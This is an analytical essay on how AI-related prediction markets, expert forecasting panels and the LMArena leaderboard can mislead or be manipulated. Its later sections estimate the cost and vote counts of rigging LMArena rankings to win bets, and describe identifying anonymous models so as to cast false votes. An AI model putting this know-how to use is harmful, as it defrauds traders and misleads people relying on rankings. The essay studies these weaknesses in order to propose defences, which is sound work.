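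The researchers divided each five-minute window into ten-second slices and compared trading on Binance before and after Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last slice rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The jump was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even odds. About a tenth of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, or a quarter when the odds were near even. A price move caused by real news should not have reversed.

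They then labelled about 1,600 windows as manipulated, the 10% with the most unusual late trading. Sides that the market gave at least a 90% chance of winning normally lost 1% of the time, but they lost 34% of the time in these windows when the late trading went against them.

The researchers used Polymarket's public trading records to estimate who gained. They identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

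Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A large sale of Bitcoin can make the favoured outcome lose whatever the seller's motive, and the researchers chose the 821 accounts because they had profited, so those profits cannot prove intent. Market makers may have been trading Bitcoin innocently, to insure themselves against losses on the contract. The researchers reply that a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to insure, and that such trades would build up gradually rather than arrive in one burst. These points and the quick reversals make manipulation the most plausible explanation.

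Late trading rose by only about 7% around Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, with no detectable effect on the price. A longer window gives Bitcoin more time to move well away from the starting price, so a small push is less likely to change the outcome. In August 2026, after Bloomberg had reported the findings, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, and soon changed the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement figure by only a sixth as much as before.

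The signs of manipulation largely disappeared after the switch. Using the same method, the researchers identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the switch, but only $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Part of that fall was to be expected, because the researchers had picked accounts that did well in the earlier period, and because manipulators can open new accounts. But late trading also no longer overturned favourites unusually often, and that finding does not depend on tracking particular accounts.

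Manipulation can also hurt contract holders who never trade with a manipulator. In the researchers' theoretical model, Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may be an attempt to manipulate the price, so they raise their prices less in response. A genuine late purchase that would otherwise have raised Bitcoin above the contract's threshold can therefore fail to do so. In one example, this reduces an ordinary buyer's chance of winning from 50% to 47%, although the contract still costs 50 cents.

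### Contracts settled by a leaderboard

Like the Meituan contract, many contracts on the "best AI model" pay out according to an Arena score at a particular moment, so they have a similar weakness. The rules in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, a page that tracks one such market, show how much depends on details:

- **Check time.** The leaderboard decides the winner as it stands at noon Eastern Time on 17 April 2026.
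- **Style control.** The contract uses the overall text score without the adjustment for style, which reduces the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers.
- **Ties.** Alphabetical order decides, so "claude-opus-4-6" would beat "claude-opus-4-6-thinking".
- **Missing data.** If the leaderboard is offline, the contract waits for it to return. If it never does, another source decides.

The score that counts is the one with style control off, so a developer might raise it by making its model's answers longer but no more useful. Under the tie rule, someone backing the plain version of Claude Opus 4.6 would need it only to tie with the "thinking" version. The rules have a provision for an outage but none for false votes that LMArena discovers after noon.

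Employees of AI companies have an advantage in this market even without casting false votes. The market included unnamed slots, apparently for models that might join the leaderboard later. A developer's staff may know that a strong new model is about to join the leaderboard, and some of them can influence the timing.

Whether false votes would be profitable depends on how much a trader could win. This market had about $67,000 in total trading, and none of the challengers to the favourite had more than $6,000. Suppose someone manages to buy 20,000 shares in a challenger at an average of 10 cents, for $2,000. If false votes then give it a 50% chance of finishing first, the shares are worth $10,000 on average, which leaves $8,000 to pay for the votes. Castle, a company that sells bot-detection software, cites simulations in which a few hundred to about a thousand votes were enough to change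 a ranking. At a thousand votes, the manipulator would break even on average by spending $8 per vote.

That may be plenty, but the real cost is unknown. A voter has to identify the right model from its anonymous answers, and many comparisons will not include that model. LMArena also has defences against coordinated voting, and anyone who sells those 20,000 shares so cheaply must doubt that the challenger can win. A small daily contract therefore looks unattractive to someone who starts with no accounts. It might suit someone who already controls many accounts, and contracts on the year-end ranking could offer much more money.

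There appears to be no documented case of anyone rigging LMArena's votes to win a prediction market contract. Castle, which has a commercial interest in finding this kind of abuse, looked for markets exposed to it and reports no cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because LMArena can see suspicious votes but not who placed the bets, and Polymarket has no access to the votes.

The closest parallel comes from music. In June 2026 a song by Malcolm Todd briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart, an outcome that traders on Kalshi had recently given about a 2.5% chance. According to Castle, Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the contract on the original chart. Anyone who held the winning shares kept the money. There is no public proof that a bettor paid for the streams, and no evidence that the singer was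 involved.

### What would reduce the problem

Employers can forbid staff to bet on confidential information. OpenAI does, and The Information reports that more companies are making sure their rules on share trading also cover prediction markets. A ban gives a company grounds for dismissal and may deter employees with well-paid jobs. But it is hard to enforce when employees can trade under pseudonyms or tip off a friend, and it has no effect on outsiders who cast false votes.

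Surveillance by the exchanges makes those bans more credible. Polymarket said it had flagged Spagnuolo's account, and by February 2026 Kalshi had banned two people it accused of insider trading. Polymarket's permanent public records help investigators because a trader cannot erase a suspicious bet. But investigators cannot tell from a well-timed bet how the trader got the information. Exchanges usually need help from the employer, which knows who had access to a secret, and they have to catch the trade before someone moves the winnings.

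Contract design is the better defence when a trader can change the settlement figure. Averaging worked well for Bitcoin because each push faded within seconds. It would work less well for an Arena score, since a false vote counts until LMArena removes it, and a manipulator could vote early enough to affect the whole averaging period. It would help more to wait a week or two before paying, as Castle suggests for figures still subject to fraud checks, and to use the corrected ranking. A delay of even a few days might have changed the result of the Spotify contract. However, winners would wait longer for their money.

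Using several resolution sources can force a manipulator to distort more than one of them, but this fails when a distortion in one can spread to the others. The Bitcoin contract's settlement price combined many exchanges, but traders who profit from price differences between exchanges quickly spread a price change on one to the rest. No such trading links AI leaderboards, so false votes on LMArena would not raise a model's score on a separate benchmark. A contract that required first place on two out of three rankings would be harder to rig, but traders would be forecasting something different, and the organiser would have to decide what happens when each ranking has a different winner.

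Position limits reduce how much a manipulator can win. If nobody could win more than $1,000 on the April contract, casting a thousand false votes would be profitable only if each cost less than a dollar. But manipulators can spread their bets over many contracts and several accounts. The 821 accounts in the Bitcoin study made an average of about $10,000 each across roughly 1,600 windows, so a limit on each contract might have had to be very low to stop them. Castle suggests limiting the size of the whole market to less than the estimated cost of an attack, which avoids this problem. For AI rankings, though, someone would first have to find out what an attack costs.

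## Forecasting panels and surveys on questions that settle late

People who answer surveys about the future of AI usually have no contract to win, so they have little reason to manipulate a price or rig a leaderboard, but they also lose no money by being wrong. Organisers of forecasting panels often score forecasts instead of taking bets, which works well for questions that settle within a year or two. But campaigners and officials like to quote forecasts of the year when AI will outperform people at every task, or the chance that it will cause human extinction, and those questions may not settle for decades, if ever.

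### How a score rewards honesty

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster privately thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening. Her expected score depends on what she tells the organiser:

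| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

She does best by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only (p − q)² depends on her answer, and it is zero when p equals q. This property makes the score a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking scores lack it. If the organiser used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, she would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

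The reward for accuracy is small even when a question settles quickly. If the organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, someone who says 80% while believing 70% expects to lose only $1 on average. If the payment comes in 2100, that dollar is worth less than 3 cents today at 5% interest. Nobody would be alive to collect a payment for correctly predicting human extinction. Forecasters who never learn the answer also can't find out what they habitually get wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to these questions for this reason, and because good early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

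### Many forecasters, few independent opinions

Organisers hope to compensate for weak individual forecasts by averaging many of them. Averaging reduces the errors that people make separately, but not the errors they share. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) forecasters with independent errors.

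If the correlation between forecasters' errors (r) is 0.3, 10 forecasters are worth 2.7 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth 3.3. The figure can't exceed 1/r, however many people join. If the organiser found 1,000 people with more varied backgrounds and r fell to 0.05, they would be worth about 20.

Nobody can measure r for a question that has not settled, and the spread of answers does not reveal it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. This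 disagreement shows only the part of the experts' errors that they do not share, so it cannot establish that their judgments are independent. If all of them had overlooked the same obstacle, every answer would be too high and the spread would look the same.

A survey's margin of error can also narrow without its respondents agreeing more. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed nearly four times as many AI researchers in 2023 as in 2022, and the confidence interval around the average forecast narrowed. They point out that the larger sample measured the average respondent's view more precisely, but that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

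Much of the shared error probably comes from shared evidence. Few measurements of AI progress go back several years, so many forecasters use the same ones. One is METR's chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's list of personal forecasts, relies partly on the chart, and LEAP asks its panellists to predict it. Colleagues may also influence one another. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. The highest answers, 60 to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. They may have reached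 those figures separately, but I am wary of counting them as three independent opinions.

Herding, in which people move towards others' answers, also raises the correlation. In a study by MIT FutureTech, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds, reading one another's reasoning and revising their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) notes that the experts answered anonymously, which limits the pressure to conform. The exchange can correct mistakes, so the final answers may well be better than the early ones. But the remaining errors are probably more alike, so the panel's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 272 people who hadn't read one another's reasoning.

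AI forecasters make the problem more extreme. If the errors of 1,000 runs of a model have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the average of those runs is worth only about 1.1 independent forecasters. Different models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably correlated too. People who consult the same models may also start to make the same mistakes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it compares one model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The objection has some merit because the human median benefits from averaging, though averaging more runs of the same model would help little.

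### Where the dates for advanced AI come from

LEAP consists of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters who did well in earlier geopolitical tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at six leading AI venues. Metaculus lets the public forecast.

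The latest LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the latest AI Impacts figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The Metaculus date comes from Grace and colleagues.

| | LEAP | AI Impacts | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Depends on the question |
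| How answers become one date | Median of the panellists' answers | Average of curves fitted to each person's answers | Median |
| When people answered | April and May 2026 | December 2024 | 2025 |
| Median date | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | 2042 | 2031 |

The LEAP date of 2050 applies only if artificial general intelligence (AGI), the panel's name for such a system, arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The answer also depends on whether most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists, so forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

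Definitions alone do not explain the differences between the dates. AI Impacts includes physical work, which should make its milestone harder to reach than LEAP's, yet its date is earlier. The surveys also differ in their respondents and in how they word their questions. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task*, the median date was 2042, but when it asked about every *occupation*, the median was 2098. This is strange, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues, who found an even larger gap in 2023, do not know the reason. They note that people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

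A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group's answers centred on a 50% chance in 17 years, or about 2040, and the second group's on a 50% chance in 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

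The organisers also have to decide how to combine the answers. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's three answers and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. The choice of average affects estimates of risk as well as dates. In the latest survey, the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 10%, but the mean was 18%, because some respondents gave very high figures.

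Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it existed. The sample is small, but the result shows that an AGI date means little without its definition. The date also depends on whether it refers to what AI can do or what people use it for. Astral Codex Ten gives an even chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and only an even chance that it would be doing half of them within the following ten years.

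### The record on questions that have settled

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups guessed too low on AI, and the superforecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that language models scored higher than forecasters expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

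The biggest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

A more recent forecast seems to be heading the same way. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

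These misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than one would expect from their number. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models could explain nearly all of them, so they are correlated, just as forecasters' errors are. Most also concern benchmarks, which have flaws, and a high benchmark score does not mean a model can do a whole job.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts also err in the other direction, by giving dates that are too early. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in 2016, and respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. Researchers had apparently come to think that the 2016 forecasts were too early. This only compares forecasts with other forecasts, and the later ones may prove too cautious. Still, it is a reason not to correct every AI forecast by making its date earlier.

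The forecasting record also provides little evidence about who is right on the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The two groups were similarly accurate on 38 short-term questions, but those results cannot settle an eightfold disagreement about the end of the century.

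### Who answers and what they have at stake

Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied, down from 15% in 2023. If the other 90% all thought the risk of extinction was zero, the median for everyone contacted would be zero. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suggested a milder version of this problem, that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey.

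Grace, in *FAQ*, gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, including the questions on extinction. Her best evidence is that people who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%, so that figure was not produced by people drawn in by a strong interest in AI risk. Those who ignored the survey may still differ in some other way. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

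Researchers at AI companies may know more about what is coming, but they also have more at stake. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Inside knowledge or shares in the company could explain this difference, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join an AI company. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic difference between respondents from industry, universities and policy in a much larger panel. The stake may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for the questions the panel was given.

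It is also hard to predict which way a person's stake in AI will bias their answer. An AI company's employees may gain if investors expect powerful AI soon, but lose if lawmakers think it is dangerous. People who work on AI safety may get more funding if the danger looks large. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. The organisers found the interviewees through their own contacts and acknowledge that the group is not representative.

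Forecasting organisations have interests too. Good Judgment, a company built around superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a Forecasting Research Institute blog post made superforecasters sound more confident that AI would soon beat them than the full report did. Good Judgment has an obvious reason to object, but anyone can check its complaint by comparing the post with the report.

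### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of disaster can help prevent the disaster. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, cites the AI Impacts survey as showing about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". His wording is narrower than the question the researchers answered, which also covered permanent disempowerment.

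Suppose the risk is 10% without new regulation and 4% with it, and a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that lawmakers will act. Her forecast is then 7%. If that forecast makes regulation certain, the risk falls to 4% and her number is out of date. A lawmaker deciding how to vote needs the 10% and the 4%, and can't work out either from the 7% alone. Forecasts of rapid progress could instead come true because they attract the investment that makes the progress happen.

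Organisers can deal with part of this by asking for a separate forecast under each policy, as the MIT FutureTech panel did. With no further action, its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. With cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding these probabilities up, because the risks overlap. Only one of the two policies will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

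### What would make panels more trustworthy

Organisers can ask about early signs of the distant event, such as next year's time horizon. These questions settle soon enough to be graded with the Brier score, and they show which forecasters are following events closely. But someone can predict benchmark scores well for years and still be wrong about whether high scores lead to mass automation or extinction. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from better forecasting methods may be limited to the next one to five years, though they think even that would be very valuable.

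Peer prediction avoids the wait for outcomes by scoring forecasters against each other. In one version, reciprocal scoring, an organiser rewards each forecaster for predicting what other capable forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the best way to match them is to aim for it too, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives on questions with checkable answers. Those who predicted their peers were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

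That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AGI or extinction. A forecaster who believes the risk is 2% and expects everyone else to say 10% earns the best score by saying 10%. The truth is a good guess at what others will say if the facts are easy to find. Otherwise, the easiest guess may be the last published median, and forecasters are then rewarded for herding around it. An organiser could reduce this by hiding earlier results, but could not hide a number as famous as the AI Impacts one.

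Publishing individual forecasts would let outsiders see who has been right and, once enough questions had settled, estimate how correlated the forecasters' errors are. Astral Codex Ten's forecasts come with a name, a definition and reasons, so readers can hold the author accountable for them. AI Impacts publishes its respondents' answers without names, so others can try different ways of combining them but can't follow one person's record. However, named forecasters may stay close to the consensus to protect their reputations.

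It would be easier for organisers to disclose forecasters' interests. They could publish median forecasts by type of employer, and separately for people who own shares in AI companies, without naming anyone. This would not remove bias, and a difference between groups could still come from one group having better information. But if the groups agreed, as they did in LEAP, readers would have less reason to suspect that financial interests had influenced the forecasts.

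## Leaderboards built from users' votes

LMArena's users vote on AI models that already exist, and new votes arrive every day, whereas forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right about AI. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site as Chatbot Arena, according to a profile by Contrary Research, and it is now called Arena.

### How votes become a ranking

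Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every AI model a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

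When A leads by 100 points, it should win about 64 of every 100 comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^−0.25) is about 0.64. With a 10-point lead, it should win only about 51 of 100, which few users would notice.

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Not every pair of models has to be compared directly, because two models can be compared through shared opponents. Votes on two models can therefore change the rank of a third. Suppose A has won 64 of 100 comparisons with B, C has won 67 of 100 with B, and A and C have never been compared. A's rating is then 100 points above B's, and C's is 123 points above B's, so C is first. If ten more people vote for B over C, C has won 67 of 110 and its lead over B shrinks to 77 points, which puts A first without any new votes on A.

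The method assumes that LMArena picks comparisons without bias, that a chain of opponents links all the models, and that voters keep asking the same kinds of questions. Even if these assumptions hold, chance affects the ratings. If the opponents are evenly matched, a rating's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is roughly 350 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 15 points after 540 votes and 11 points after 1,000, the minimum that LMArena requires under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

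Ratings near the top can be so close that very few votes decide the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found this on Chatbot Arena and similar fragility on leaderboards for vision, web design and search.

### Why the best of ten versions looks too good

Selective disclosure means testing several versions of a model, or running several tests, and publishing only the best result. It can raise a score even when every vote is honest.

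Suppose a company submits ten equally good versions whose true rating is 1,300, and each gets 540 votes. Some will score above 1,300 by luck and others below. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 23 points, above the true rating. If the company publishes only that version, readers see a rating of about 1,323.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score with 540 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
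|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 13 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 23 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 30 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 34 points | 14 points |

New votes gradually reduce the part of the score that came from luck. If the chosen version gets another 2,000 votes after its release and LMArena counts all of them together, the expected excess falls from 23 points to about 5. But by then, news outlets may already have reported the launch-day rank.

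If the versions really differ, new votes do not remove the advantage of testing several, because the company has found the one that is best at winning votes on LMArena. A competitor that tests only one version cannot make that choice. Whether the resulting ranking misleads anyone depends on how closely LMArena's voters and their questions resemble the people who will use the model and what they will ask.

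### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that LMArena showed one of their models less often than competitors' models.

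"The Leaderboard Illusion" used about 5,800 comparisons collected from LMArena's live site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. It found 27 versions from Meta, all tested in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google. LMArena's separate vision leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. The paper found none from academic laboratories, and concluded that LMArena had told only some providers that they could test several versions and publish one.

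In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring any provider. It said any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that since the start of 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also said its policy had been public since March 2024. That policy, published by LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, limited the leaderboard to models that the public could use. But LMArena also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. This suggests that the old policy did not make it clear, so a small laboratory could easily have missed the opportunity.

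LMArena also defended itself by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this does not answer the complaint about cherry-picking, and wrote that it is "also obscuring a valuable signal" about how well companies build useful models.

### How much private testing helps

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several versions of a model and keeps the best. They estimated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions but about 50 points from testing twenty, and these estimates are hard to reconcile. LMArena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the versions' scores varied. It estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank towards zero as new votes arrived.

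LMArena's figure is close to the 14 points in the table above, and it seems the better estimate of luck alone. For the best of ten versions to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times the chance error after 1,000 votes. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the versions. LMArena does not count those differences as a distortion, because it says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

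The researchers also ran two small experiments on the live site in March 2025. In the first, they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. In the second, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena answered that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not rebut the researchers' argument, because a company exploits that noise when it publishes the higher score. The margins also overlap slightly for the larger models, so that gap may be partly luck too. Two pairs of models are far too few to measure how much a company usually gains by picking the higher score.

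### Unequal access to voters' questions

A company that runs its own model also sees every question LMArena sends to it, and can use those questions to improve the next version. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a startup. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

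Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. LMArena accused the researchers of understating the share of open models, which it put at 40.9% instead of about 9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The 9% covers only fully open-source models, and Singh and colleagues separately report 29.7% for other models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

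To find out how much LMArena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from LMArena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained without LMArena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose to 42.7% when LMArena data made up 30% of the training mix, and to 49.9% when it made up 70%. Scores on the general knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% without LMArena data to 64.4% with the 30% mix and 65.9% with the 70% mix.

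The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that no human had voted in the experiment. ArenaHard ranks models much as LMArena's voters do, with a correlation of 98.6%, but this may not hold for a model trained on similar questions. The experiment shows that a developer can improve a lot on LMArena's kind of question without improving in general, but not how many Arena points that is worth. Some of the advantage probably carries over to Arena scores, because voters repeat questions. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Training on voters' questions is close to contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions.

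### Models that stop competing

LMArena also has to remove old models. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. It had dropped nearly 90% of the open models and 80% of the closed ones.

This matters because voters' questions change over time. The share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but was removed in 2023 would not have benefited from the change. In a simulation with four models and 2,000 comparisons, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through. When they also removed one model at that point, the final order of the others changed. The simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking, but it does not measure how much they had distorted LMArena's.

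LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly. The peer-reviewed version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats the main criticisms, though its abstract attributes the 27 versions to "one provider" without naming Meta.

### The Llama 4 model that the public did not get

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. This puzzled users, who didn't think it was better than some of the models ranked below it. A likely explanation is that LMArena had a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

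In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters. LMArena added the public version to the site, released more than 2,000 comparisons so that outsiders could judge the answers, and announced new rules.

More votes would not have corrected this error, because people were voting on a different model from the one they could use. The case also gives some support to the worry about private testing, since a version designed to please voters did very well with them, but it does not show how much of the high rank came from trying 27 versions.

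### What LMArena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. LMArena has clearly adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested version's score, with no retractions | LMArena shares the results of anonymous tests privately, and developers can withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time | Developers can test several versions, subject to capacity |
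| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every model removed | A public list of retired models |

LMArena has made other changes. If a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, LMArena now labels the model's score "preliminary" until it has enough new votes, though the policy doesn't say how many. Once LMArena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or prevent LMArena from publishing the score.

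A developer can still get a score before the general release by offering the model to the public early on LMArena. It must confirm in writing that it intends to release this same model, and LMArena removes the score if the released model differs. This rule addresses the Llama 4 problem, but it depends on someone noticing the difference. The April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The current version no longer includes the sentence allowing this.

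### False votes, chosen questions and extra models

Outsiders can also try to change the ranking, and hiding the models' names only helps if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer. They then added false votes to a copy of LMArena's records containing about 1.7 million real ones. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 false votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127, and moving the last-ranked model up four places took 381.

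The attack is harder than these totals suggest, because any one model rarely appears in a comparison. Casting the 696 votes required about 45,000 comparisons. In the earlier example of someone rigging a Polymarket contract, the manipulator could afford to spend $8,000 on votes, or only 18 cents per comparison.

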